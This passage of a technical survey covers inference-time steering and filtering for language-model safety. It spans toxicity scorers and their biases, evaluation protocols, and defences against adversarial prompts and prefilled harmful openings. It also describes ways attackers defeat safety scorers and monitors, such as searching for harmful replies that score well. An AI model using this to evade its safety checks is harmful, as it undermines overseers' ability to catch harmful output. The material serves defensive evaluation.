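#### Context and length

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, who it was written to or what it replies to, so a threat that a character quotes and a threat to the user can get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels replies to hate speech as hateful and misses hate that takes background knowledge to recognize.

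They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit doesn't affect 20-token continuations, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested LTLA on continuations of 1,000 tokens, which usually run to more than 4,000 characters. Unless they split the text, the scores covered little more than the first tenth of each continuation. A text many times as long has far more room for a toxic passage, yet unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.369 on the long continuations and 0.385 on the short ones. The long-output result is therefore weak evidence that steering still works after the first few sentences.

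#### A score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

Users often treat the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised it on data that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such data, that score is nine times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones. The chance that a text with this score is toxic would then be about 22% in a collection where 3% of texts are toxic, and less than 3% where 0.3% are.

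As steering makes toxic text rarer, false alarms should account for more of what the detector flags. Consistent with this, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores after strong detoxification. With RAD at β = 100, about 50 of Deng and Raffel's 10,000 prompts still had continuations flagged as toxic, and many of those may be harmless. Increasing β to remove them could reduce fluency for no benefit.

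#### Dialects and identity groups

A detector can also learn to treat a group's language, or a mention of the group, as a sign of toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition on this kind of bias. RAD's training data came from that competition.

Albert Xu, Eshaan Pathak and colleagues showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that the problem also affects steered text. Several methods, including GeDi and PPLM, made language models worse at continuing African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss that year. Both teams used older detectors and models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

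The detectors are still biased. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged LGBTQ content, reclaimed slurs and African American English too often, while it missed hate against marginalised groups. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias*, a study of German text, found that moderators who relied on Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Bias around identity terms may have lessened somewhat, since the prompts that Pozzobon and colleagues saw move from toxic to non-toxic often contained words such as "black" and "white".

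Steering can magnify a small bias in the scorer. If a scorer rates a sentence 0.1 more toxic because it mentions a gay couple, RAD at β = 50 divides the odds of that mention by about 150. A grader with the same bias would count this as an improvement. The comparisons on GPT-2 Large could not reveal this effect because they report averages over all prompts. Even for BOLD, which was built to compare text about different social groups, Saglam and Kalogerias report only one overall average.

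#### Polite but dangerous text

Perspective measures rudeness, not whether an answer helps someone commit a crime, so toxic rates can be low even on questions meant to elicit harmful answers. On AttaQ, which consists of such questions, Qwen3 4B without steering had a toxic rate of only 0.016, and GPT-2 Large had 0.072.

On the same questions, RAD at β = 100 lowered GPT-2 Large's toxic rate to 0.005. Its answers became less rude, but the toxic rate doesn't measure whether they became less useful to a criminal. Although GPT-2 Large is a poor source of dangerous instructions, this kind of harm may matter much more than swearing for more capable models. Measuring it requires a classifier for unsafe answers, such as the one Lin and Zhang used to test their steering method, or reviewers who know the subject.

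### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and will not offer direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old and new text together, which was the best way to deal with the changing versions.

None of the available classifiers is a full replacement. Hartmann and colleagues found none that had both a fixed version others can cite and a clear statement of what it measures.

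| Tool | Main attraction | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Public weights, so the version can stay fixed | Same idea of toxicity as Jigsaw's data; counts swearing as toxic whatever the tone; 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | Thirteen fixed categories; OpenAI can change the model behind the "latest" name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Public weights; the user writes the policy | Scores depend on the wording of the policy, which researchers often fail to record |

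An open classifier is the practical choice for GPT-2 Large. The RoBERTa-based classifier that Troshin and colleagues used has the advantage of published reference values for RAD. A model that takes a written policy is more suitable for dangerous advice, provided the researcher publishes the exact policy with the results.

Hartmann and colleagues have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which they recommend using only for historical comparison. A researcher can score the same texts with a new classifier to see how the two scales relate. Converting scores for newly steered text would be risky, because steering favours text that a scorer rates well, and this may change the relation between the two classifiers. Anyone who still has access should score their unsteered and steered outputs before the closure and save the text, the scores and the date.

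### A measurement protocol

The following procedure is for the final test, after the developer has chosen a steering strength.

1. *Keep the conditions equal.* Use the prompts set aside during tuning, with the same sampling settings and number of samples for steered and unsteered text. Report ordinary and provocative prompts separately. If users will have a different temperature, test at that one too.

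2. *Use separate scorers for steering and grading.* The grader should have different training data as well as a different name. Two graders are better than one, and a lead that appears under only one of them needs human checking. For harm other than rudeness, add a grader that measures that harm.

3. *Score everything together.* Run all outputs, including the baseline and any rival method, through one version of the grader. Publish the text, the scores, the version and the date. Leave out rival methods whose outputs are unavailable, or mark their scores as not comparable.

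4. *Report the uncertainty.* Compare methods prompt by prompt, since some prompts are much harder than others, and estimate the margin of error by resampling prompts rather than single continuations. With 1,199 prompts, a toxic rate of 0.046 has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points.

5. *Have people rate a sample.* Hide which method wrote each text. Raters should see some outputs that the grader passed, because a sample of flagged outputs reveals only false alarms. Suppose the grader flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and raters find 60% of a sample of these harmful, along with 1% of a sample of the rest. The estimate is 120 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and 98 among the 9,800 others, so the grader missed almost half of the harm. For text in a dialect or about a particular group, some of the raters should belong to that group.

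6. *Test long outputs.* Generate text as long as users will see. Split it into overlapping passages that fit within the grader's input limit, and report both the worst passage and the share of passages that are harmful. Show how the rate changes from the beginning to the end. Compare texts of equal length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a bad passage.

7. *Look for lost language.* Count how often harmless continuations mention identity groups with and without steering. Then take harmless text in different dialects and measure how much steering lowers the probability of each next word. With RAD, the calculation should cover only words among the k candidates, because all others have a probability of zero. A much larger drop for one dialect than for another is a cost that the toxicity score does not record.

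8. *Test ordinary usefulness.* For GPT-2 Large, raters can judge whether continuations of harmless prompts are fluent and stay on topic, as they did for DExperts. Report diversity alongside perplexity, with the same reference model throughout. For a model that follows instructions, measure accuracy on normal tasks and the share of harmless requests it refuses, with steering switched on.

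## Testing under adversarial prompts

Researchers test steering on prompts of very different difficulty. Ordinary prompts are harmless openings that a model might continue with harmful text. Toxic prompts, usually taken from unpleasant web pages, already contain insults or threats. A person or program writes adversarial prompts to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. Plain harmful questions fall between toxic and adversarial prompts because they request something harmful without disguise.

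With GPT-2 Large, RAD lowered the toxic rate on ordinary prompts, on the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on AttaQ's plain harmful questions. The GPT-2 Large results do not include adversarial prompts.

The people who wrote the challenging prompts were not trying to get past a scorer, though the prompts can look like attacks. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) likewise describes the toxic prompts in earlier detoxification work as "naturally occurring" and treats prompts built to get around safety training as a different problem.

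GPT-2 Large has no safety training to bypass, so an attack on the steered model would have to target the scorer or the sampling program. The evidence on adversarial prompts comes from chat models that have safety training.

### Why steering might hold, and why it might not

An adversarial prompt can disguise a request for dangerous instructions, but the attack succeeds only if the reply contains them. A scorer that evaluates the reply can therefore detect the harm even when the request looks innocent. This applies only partly to RAD, because its scorer takes both the prompt and the generated text as input, so a misleading prompt can affect the score.

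A reward signal can steer the model away from harm only if at least one of the base model's top candidates is harmless. One neutral word can often make a toxic sentence harmless, but once a reply has begun to list dangerous steps, there may be no likely next word that leads away from them.

Attacks can also produce text unlike the scorer's training data. RAD's scorer was trained on comments from news sites and may be unreliable on role-play, code or other languages. Even a scorer trained on the right kind of text may miss harm that lies in the meaning rather than the wording. The first steps of a dangerous procedure can be identical to those of a harmless one, so the scorer may not detect the problem until much of the reply is complete.

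Most benchmark prompts target a model's own refusals, but attackers can also target the scorer. Someone who can query the steered system can keep looking for requests whose replies are harmful but score well. Increasing β does not help against these replies because their scores are already high.

### Reading harm from the reply

There is good experimental evidence that harm becomes easier to recognise as a reply continues. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of a chat model's reply. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse immediately after this header. If the model starts a harmful reply instead, it tends to continue it.

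Zhang and colleagues inserted a second copy of the header partway through replies and examined the model's internal activations there. At the start of a reply, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Later in the reply, they became easy to separate at the inserted header, while the activations at the last ordinary token became more mixed. (SASA, which steers with the base model's activations, reads the last ordinary token, so it may be using a poor position for this kind of harm.)

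They built two defences on this finding. The first, rethinking, inserts the header at regular intervals and lets the model write up to 20 tokens after it. If these contain a refusal, the program shows the refusal and stops the reply. The second replaces the extra text with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the inserted header. They trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, sampling each one every 25 tokens. Both methods stop the reply when they detect harm, without changing the probabilities of individual tokens.

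In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply and checked whether each defence would stop it. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests:

| Defence | Harmful replies stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1% |
| Extra training to refuse midway through a reply | 47–61% |
| Rethinking | 79–94% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 91–95% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate safety classifier | 96–100% |
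| Linear probe | 99.7–100% |

The separate classifiers did nearly as well as the probe, so the benefit comes mainly from reading the reply. The probe's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the reply's length, while a separate classifier takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four standard attacks that alter the request. These succeeded against Gemma 2 9B more than half the time without a defence and 2% of the time with the probe. Extra safety training was much less reliable. Against one of the attacks, the retrained Gemma model failed 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original.

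The 2% attack success rate is probably too low. An attack counted as successful only if none of the checks, run every 25 tokens, raised a flag, so a flag raised after the harmful passage still counted as a successful defence. No independent judge assessed what the user had already received. The main set also had only 50 requests, and the attacks targeted the model's refusals rather than the probe.

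On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the reported refusal rate is 14.0% for the original Gemma model and 0.4% with the probe. The 0.4% counts only requests that the probe flagged. A user would also encounter the model's usual refusals, which the probe did not reduce.

Neither defence applies directly to GPT-2 Large, because it has no assistant header and never learned to refuse. A separate model that classifies the continuation would apply directly.

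### When a safe continuation is out of reach

Some interfaces let the caller supply the first words of the model's reply. An attacker can supply a harmful opening, which tests whether steering can still make the rest of the reply harmless. GPT-2 Large only continues text, so any prompt given to it works much like a supplied opening.

SafeDecoding steers a chat model with a copy that has had further safety training. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, give its rule as

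$$F(v) = P(v) + \alpha\,\big(P'(v) - P(v)\big)$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the next-token probabilities from the original model and the safer copy. The program rescales the values of $F$ and samples from them, but only among tokens that both models rank highly, and only for the first few tokens of a reply.

Suppose the original model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.1% and the safer model gives it 90%. With α = 0.8, the formula gives 72% before rescaling. But if the word is not among the original model's top candidates, the program sets its probability to zero.

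Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), a method from Wang and colleagues, pairs a large model with a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to recover from harmful openings. The small model proposes several tokens at a time, and the large model checks them together. If the combined system accepts most proposals, SSD gives the small model little weight. If it rejects many, as it typically does for harmful requests, SSD gives the small model more weight and allows candidate tokens from either model's list.

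The table shows how often a harmful opening of ten tokens led to a harmful reply. A language model not used for the steering judged the replies.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. Its restricted candidate list may explain this, but two other factors could also have contributed. Its safer model had not learned to recover from harmful openings, and it stops steering after a few tokens. When Wang and colleagues combined SafeDecoding's rule with their own small model, a low α gave too little protection and a high α badly damaged performance on maths problems, which supports the candidate list explanation. SafeDecoding is more useful against other attacks, and on Vicuna it did slightly better than SSD against three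 attacks that change the request.

SSD generated tokens 8% to 29% faster than the undefended models, but the small model's weaknesses still affected the output. Llama 2 13B's score on grade-school maths fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. The defence also weakened as harmful openings got longer, and 8% to 15% of replies were harmful when the opening was 40 tokens long.

#### Going back and trying again

Another way to recover is to delete the harmful passage. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hides the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks the text. If the guard detects harm, the program deletes the hidden tokens and writes new ones, up to five times.

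They tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on plain harmful requests from BeaverTails, not on disguised ones. Without a defence, 12.3% of replies were harmful. The results with CARE depended on how the program rewrote the deleted passage. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the reply to GPT-4o's:

| Way of rewriting | Harmful replies | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.1% | 58.3 |
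| ARGS, with the guard as scorer | 6.6% | 56.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6 |
| Self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0 |

Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a version of the model without safety training, much as DExperts subtracts those of its anti-expert. In self-criticism, the model writes a short apology for its harmful text and then continues generating.

Ordinary sampling helped little, presumably because the same continuations remained likely. Starting the new passage with an apologetic phrase lowered the harmful share to 6.1%. A few inserted words can make a refusal likely, whereas a scorer can select a refusal only if one appears among the candidates.

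Steering only after an alarm also worked better than steering all the time. Constant contrastive decoding at the same strength left 6.6% of replies harmful and reduced quality to almost zero. Constant ARGS left 11.6% harmful, barely fewer than with no defence.

Going back further reduced harmful replies more than trying more often did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped helping once the share of harmful replies fell to about 4.5%. Larger buffers reduced the share to about 1%, but users then waited for an average of 120 tokens in total.

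#### Searching through more candidates

More computation can help, but progress is slow. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B harmful ten-token openings and compared several ways of searching for a safe continuation, each with the same total computation. The existing methods used Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer.

| Method | Attack success, HEx-PHI requests | Attack success, Ai2 requests |
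|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Beam search keeps several partial replies and repeatedly extends the best ones, while Monte Carlo tree search explores branches and returns to promising ones. Both did worse than best-of-N because they run the scorer so often, which leaves less computation for generating text. SAFFRON-1 is a beam search whose scorer rates every possible next token in one run, as the single-run version of RAD does.

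On the HEx-PHI requests, SAFFRON-1's failure rate fell from 82.7% when it kept one partial reply to 33.6% when it kept 64. Each doubling of the number kept removed about 14% of the remaining failures. If that pace continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would take several hundred million partial replies. The search considers only tokens to which the base model assigns a fairly high probability, which may explain part of the slow decline. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about complete answers.

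Qiu and colleagues also found that their scorer is unreliable for tokens that never appeared in its training data, including many non-English ones. They prove that training leaves part of the score for such tokens at its starting value, so an attack that led the model towards them could produce meaningless rewards. SAFFRON-1 prevents this by banning those tokens, which makes the method unsuitable for users who need them.

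### Changing the prompt until the reply passes

Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA), from Saglam and Kalogerias, applies TIDE's prompt-embedding adjustment to chat models. It replaces the toxicity score with ratings from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text in 13 categories such as violence, self-harm and illicit activity. TSA adjusts the embeddings until the highest rating falls below 0.1 or ten rounds have passed.

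The adversarial prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests rewritten in disguised forms. Another 400 requests, from the HarmBench collection, were harmful but undisguised. The table shows how many prompts led to a reply that the moderation service flagged:

| Model | Adversarial (2,000), before | After TSA | Direct (400), before | After TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
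| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

Three other defences left many more flagged replies on Llama 3.1 8B. On the adversarial prompts, SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a request and takes a majority vote, reduced the count from 218 to 122. AdaSteer, which shifts the model's activations, reduced it to 85, and RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings, reduced it to 199. AdaSteer and RESTA slightly increased the number of flagged replies to direct requests.

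#### The same service steers and grades

As with TIDE, the same scorer is used to decide when to stop and to count failures, so these zeros are almost guaranteed. For the four models with no flags left, the highest scores on harmful prompts were between 0.096 and 0.100, just below the stopping threshold. New replies to the adjusted prompts would probably exceed it sometimes, so the table seems to describe the replies that had already passed.

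TSA also leaves a reply unchanged if the service gives it a low score at the start. With Llama 3.1 8B, it adjusted the replies to only 218 of the 2,000 adversarial prompts. If those 218 replies were all harmful and the service recognised 80% of harmful replies, about 55 other harmful replies would have reached the user, and the table would still have shown zero.

Saglam and Kalogerias note that a refusal can also wrongly get a high harm score if it repeats the harmful request. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rewording refusals.

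TSA has a large advantage because the rival defences had no access to the service that graded them. Best-of-N with the same service and the same number of replies would be a fairer comparison, preferably at a temperature above the 0.1 used here so that the replies differ. Saglam and Kalogerias report no results from a second grader for TSA, although most of TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large had disappeared under a second grader.

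Retrying may explain part of TSA's success, as it may for TIDE. Results for Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed when TSA estimated the direction of each adjustment from one random change instead of eight, even though this made an already rough estimate rougher.

#### What the other tests cover

TSA did not raise the average moderation score for any model on 210 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It probably did little damage, since most of these prompts needed no adjustment. But a needless refusal also scores as safe, so the test cannot show whether the adjusted replies were still useful.

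Each reply was at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so the tests did not measure harm that would have appeared later in a longer reply. The attacks were also fairly weak, since even without a defence the service flagged replies to only 1% to 14% of the adversarial prompts.

Saglam and Kalogerias tried to make replies more harmful by running the method in reverse, but had little success. They interpret this as evidence that safety training makes nearby embeddings resistant to small changes. The experiment did not test TSA against an informed attacker, who could reword the request and look for harmful replies that the moderation service misses.

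The results for Gemma 3 1B suggest that TSA depends on the model's existing safety training, as Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge. TIDE reduced toxicity on GPT-2 Large, but that only required less offensive continuations. GPT-2 Large does not tend to refuse dangerous requests, so there is no refusal behavior for small adjustments to bring out.

### What a formal guarantee assumes

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that each individual reply is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. LARA limits only the average harm.

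Their method, InferenceGuard, starts from a cost model that assigns a harm cost to each token in its context. A reply is safe if its total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(x, y_{<t}, y_t) \le d$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later tokens less weight. The program keeps track of the remaining budget. In the theory, a reply that uses it up receives an infinite penalty, and the goal is to find the way of generating text with the lowest expected penalty.

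This is safe because the expected penalty would be infinite if replies exceeded the budget with any probability above zero. An optimal method with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within the budget with probability one.

The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- *The cost model is right about harm.* The theorem limits the measured cost. If the model gives a dangerous reply a cost of zero, the reply counts as safe.
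- *Costs are never negative.* Otherwise, a harmless passage could make up for a harmful one. The cost scores in LARA's experiments were often negative, so a developer would have to convert them first.
- *A reply within the budget exists.* If every possible reply exceeds it, no finite penalty is possible.
- *The program finds the optimum.* This would require an exhaustive search or a perfect forecast of how each partial reply will end.

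In practice, InferenceGuard samples a limited number of blocks, uses a trained network to predict whether each will lead to a safe reply, and replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. An optimal search would still prefer any safe reply under this finite penalty, so the limited search matters more. With Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of replies stayed within the limit, so about one in eleven broke a limit that was supposed to hold with certainty. With Beaver 7B, a safety-trained model, all replies stayed within it. The same cost model defined the limit and measured the results.

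An operator can meet the cost model's limit more simply by sampling replies, checking them and returning a fixed refusal if none passes. The output then always meets the limit, as long as the refusal itself does. Better search can make the replies more useful, but it cannot correct the cost model's mistakes.

Ji and colleagues leave to future work whether their guarantee holds under adversarial prompts. The proof does not depend on how the request is worded, but an attack can make safe replies too rare for the search to find, or produce harmful ones that the cost model scores as safe. A guarantee against attackers would need a limit on the cost model's errors for text that an attacker has influenced, which the theorem does not provide.

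### A test plan

The earlier measurement protocol still applies, including its separate grader, human checks and full-length outputs. Adversarial testing also needs a matched set of prompts for each harmful request, made up of a plain version, several disguised versions and a harmless request that sounds similar. Each prompt is run with steering on and off. Comparing the results shows whether a failure comes from the subject or the disguise. GPT-2 Large does not follow requests, so its prompts should be text openings that could continue either harmfully or harmlessly.

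The grader should read both the request and the reply and judge whether the reply gives harmful help, so that a refusal that repeats the request does not count as a failure. Human checks should focus on replies with high rewards. Comparing a more complicated method with best-of-N, using the same scorer and the same amount of computation, shows whether the more complicated method improves the results.

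Testing with fixed prompts should be only the first stage. In the second, testers who know how the defence works should try to defeat it while seeing the model's replies. In the third, they should also see the scorer's ratings, as attackers could if the scorer's weights were public. The testers should work separately from the developers, with an agreed number of attempts and amount of computation, and they should keep successful prompts secure.

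The results should show the attack success rate by number of attempts. If a defence fails 2% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so it is better to measure the cumulative rate than to calculate it. Results that show no successful attacks should also include the sample size.

The developer should record how much harmful text the user sees before the program intervenes. For chat models, the tests should include harmful openings of different lengths, because defences that work after 10 tokens can weaken after 40. If the interface does not let users supply an opening, the developer should report the results of these tests separately.

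Conversations need their own test because replies that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The grader should assess the whole conversation as well as each reply. If the scorer receives only the latest reply, the developer should also try giving it the earlier turns.

An evaluation should count every refusal of a harmless request, whether it comes from the base model, the steering or a fixed message. The counting method can change the result a great deal. On XSTest, SafeDecoding had a false-refusal rate of 28.4% when a language model judged the replies and 65.6% when a program searched for typical refusal phrases. People should therefore review a sample of the replies, including some that avoid the question without openly refusing it.

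## Choosing between steering, retraining and filtering

The two main alternatives to steering GPT-2 Large away from harmful text are retraining and filtering. Retraining changes the model's weights once and does not slow generation. Filtering does not change the model, but blocks or replaces any output that a classifier flags as harmful. Deng and Raffel report that the steering method RAD matches retraining, but their evidence is weaker than their results table suggests.

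### Does steering match retraining?

Their comparison includes three retrained versions of GPT-2 Large:

- *DAPT*, or domain-adaptive pretraining: Liu and colleagues trained the model for three more passes through the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 63 million tokens.
- *PPO*: Lu and colleagues scored the model's own continuations with Perspective and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring text more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
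- *Quark*: Lu and colleagues sorted the model's continuations into five groups by Perspective score and trained it to write text from whichever group a special token names, so that the token for the best group can steer it later.

| Model | Scored in | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 2023 | 0.270 | 0.093 | 31.21 |
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
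| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| RAD, β = 10 to 300 | 2023 | 0.265 to 0.099 | 0.076 to 0.001 | 12.54 to 19.97 |

Only DAPT and RAD have toxicity scores from the same version of Perspective. Even at its weakest setting, RAD was slightly less toxic than DAPT, so steering beats further training on clean text in this comparison.

The comparison of RAD with PPO and Quark is much less certain. If all of the fall in Perspective's scores between 2021 and 2023 came after Lu and colleagues finished scoring in May 2022, RAD would need a β between 100 and 200 to match Quark. If the fall came earlier, Quark's score of 0.196 needs no adjustment, and RAD beats it at β = 50. A newer version of Perspective might also detect toxic text that the version used to train Quark missed. Saglam and Kalogerias could have settled the question in their 2026 re-run, but they left out retrained models.

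Human raters found much smaller differences than Perspective's scores showed. On 100 prompts, they judged Quark less toxic than DAPT in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%, although the Perspective scores published at the time were 0.196 for Quark and 0.428 for DAPT. They judged Quark less toxic than DExperts in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. As in the DExperts ratings, raters saw only single continuations, so this test could easily miss a difference in rare bad outputs.

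#### A comparison with a fixed grader

Deng and Raffel ran a second experiment that doesn't rely on Perspective, which changes over time. They steered negative prompts towards positive endings and positive prompts towards negative ones, then graded the results with a sentiment classifier whose weights are fixed. When the goal is a negative ending, a lower share of positive text is better.

| Method | Positive endings after negative prompts | Perplexity | Positive endings after positive prompts | Perplexity |
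|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.1% | 15.16 | 32.2% | 15.54 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 14.54 | 27.5% | 14.72 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 43.9% | 16.70 | 50.0% | 17.79 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.23 | 28.8% | 40.10 |

RAD came close to PPO in the positive direction, and with stronger steering it did much better than both retrained models, PPO and Quark. In the negative direction, it came close to Quark's result only at a perplexity of 40. Retraining therefore did better at similar fluency, although PPO and Quark again had the advantage of being trained on the grader's own scores.

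Retraining also worked on unfamiliar prompts. On story openings from a different dataset, Quark's toxic rate was 0.018, compared with 0.156 for DExperts and 0.610 for the original model.

### Newer models and better baselines

Chittepu and colleagues compared steering with retraining, using 3-billion-parameter models they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. One retrained baseline, Safe RLHF, uses reinforcement learning to increase helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The other, SafeDPO, trains directly on preference pairs adjusted for safety.

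With Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether scoring models or GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs. Best-of-20 with LARA's calibrated penalty was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless according to the scoring models, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal. The token-level methods did worse than best-of-20.

These results don't compare the methods at equal compute. Best-of-20 generates 20 replies for every one it returns, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about as much computation as a 60-billion-parameter model generating one reply, plus the computation for scoring. An operator who has that much compute should also consider a larger retrained model.

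Steering also required training. Chittepu and colleagues trained the reward and cost models on two A100 GPUs, the same hardware they used for SafeDPO, which needs neither model. Safe RLHF needs both models and a further training stage, which they ran on four GPUs. Steering therefore saves the most training for a developer who already has suitable reward and cost models.

Results for general preferences are closer. In the tests described earlier, GenARM and FaRMA performed about as well as DPO, but GenARM used about twice as much compute per token.

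*UniDetox* (2025) uses GPT-2 XL to produce text that makes a model less toxic when the model trains on it. The same text worked on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B without new tuning for each model. Each model still needs its own training run, but the developer doesn't have to design a new one. This weakens a common argument for steering, which is that developers can reuse a scorer but have to retrain every model separately.

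On GPT-2 XL, UniDetox reduced toxicity more than DExperts did, although its strongest setting made the text less varied. In a control experiment, training on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also reduced toxicity, and on OPT-6.7B it did so more than DExperts. Some of UniDetox's benefit may therefore come from training on almost any GPT-2 text, and DExperts may have been a weak baseline on OPT-6.7B.

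### When retraining becomes cheaper

Retraining has a one-time cost, while steering adds a cost to every token. If retraining takes $C_R$ GPU-hours, training the scorer takes $C_S$ and steering adds $s$ GPU-hours per token, the two routes cost the same after

$$V = \frac{C_R - C_S}{s}$$

tokens. The price of a GPU-hour cancels out if both routes use the same hardware.

Training with Quark took about 100 GPU-hours. DExperts' small experts took about three hours to train, and RAD's scorer would take about 18 hours at the same training speed, since five passes through 1.8 million comments come to roughly 590 million tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the small experts increased the time GPT-2 Large took to generate a 20-token continuation from 0.094 to 0.186 seconds.

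The table assumes that the GPUs in the two studies are equally fast, that RAD's running time grows in proportion to its FLOPs, and that the single-run scorer takes as long to train as the original one.

| Steering method | Scorer training | Extra time per 20 tokens | Break-even with Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, small experts | 3 hours | 0.092 s | 76 million tokens |
| DExperts, large experts | 16 hours | 0.240 s | 25 million tokens |
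| RAD, 20 candidates | 18 hours | 0.225 s | 26 million tokens |
| RAD, single-run scorer | 18 hours | 0.011 s | 530 million tokens |

A service that generates a million tokens a day would reach the break-even point after 26 days with ordinary RAD and after about a year and a half with the single-run version. Deng and Raffel passed the break-even point for ordinary RAD during their own evaluation, where the seven settings with 20 candidates produced about 35 million tokens. Steering is usually cheaper for research and small products, while retraining is usually cheaper for a busy service with a stable policy.

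Several assumptions can move these figures a lot:

- *Failed training runs.* Lu and colleagues searched over three settings for Quark. If a developer needs ten full runs, the break-even point for ordinary RAD rises from 26 million tokens to about 310 million.
- *Changes in the rules.* Each change to the policy may need another retraining run. If an operator can make the same change by adjusting β, each 100-hour run avoided pays for another 32 million tokens of RAD.
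- *The size of the model.* LLaMA 65B uses about 91 times as much compute per token as GPT-2 Large. If training costs grew by the same factor and RAD used a TinyLlama scorer, the break-even point would be about 220 million tokens. A service that writes a million 200-token replies a day would reach that in just over a day.

The calculation also assumes equally good results. By the same estimate, DAPT would take only about 30 GPU-hours and break even with RAD after 4 million tokens, but it produces more toxic text than RAD at every steering strength Deng and Raffel tested.

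### Filtering the output

The simplest filter runs a classifier on the finished text and replaces the text with a fixed message if its score is above a threshold. Another kind generates new responses until one passes. The filter in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic, which is the same as best-of-10.

Filtering with retries adds little compute when harmful text is rare. A classifier the size of GPT-2 Small adds about 12% to GPT-2 Large's compute. If the classifier rejects 3% of continuations, the program writes an average of 1.03 continuations per prompt and uses about 1.15 times the unsteered compute. RAD with 20 candidates uses 3.4 times. Retrying uses less compute than RAD until about two-thirds of continuations are rejected. At a rejection rate of 95%, retrying takes an average of 20 attempts and about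 22 times the unsteered compute, so steering is much more attractive for provocative prompts.

A filter also leaves the responses it accepts unchanged. If the scorer is slightly biased against mentions of a particular group, strong steering makes all such mentions rarer, while a filter blocks only those that the bias pushes over its threshold. But a filter's mistakes are more visible, because the user loses the whole response rather than getting slightly different wording.

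Retraining can build the same bias into the weights. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to prevent this by training their reward model on several related tasks before using it to retrain the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Their reward model processes text in both directions, which suits retraining or filtering but would require a lot of computation for token-level steering.

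#### A deployed filter

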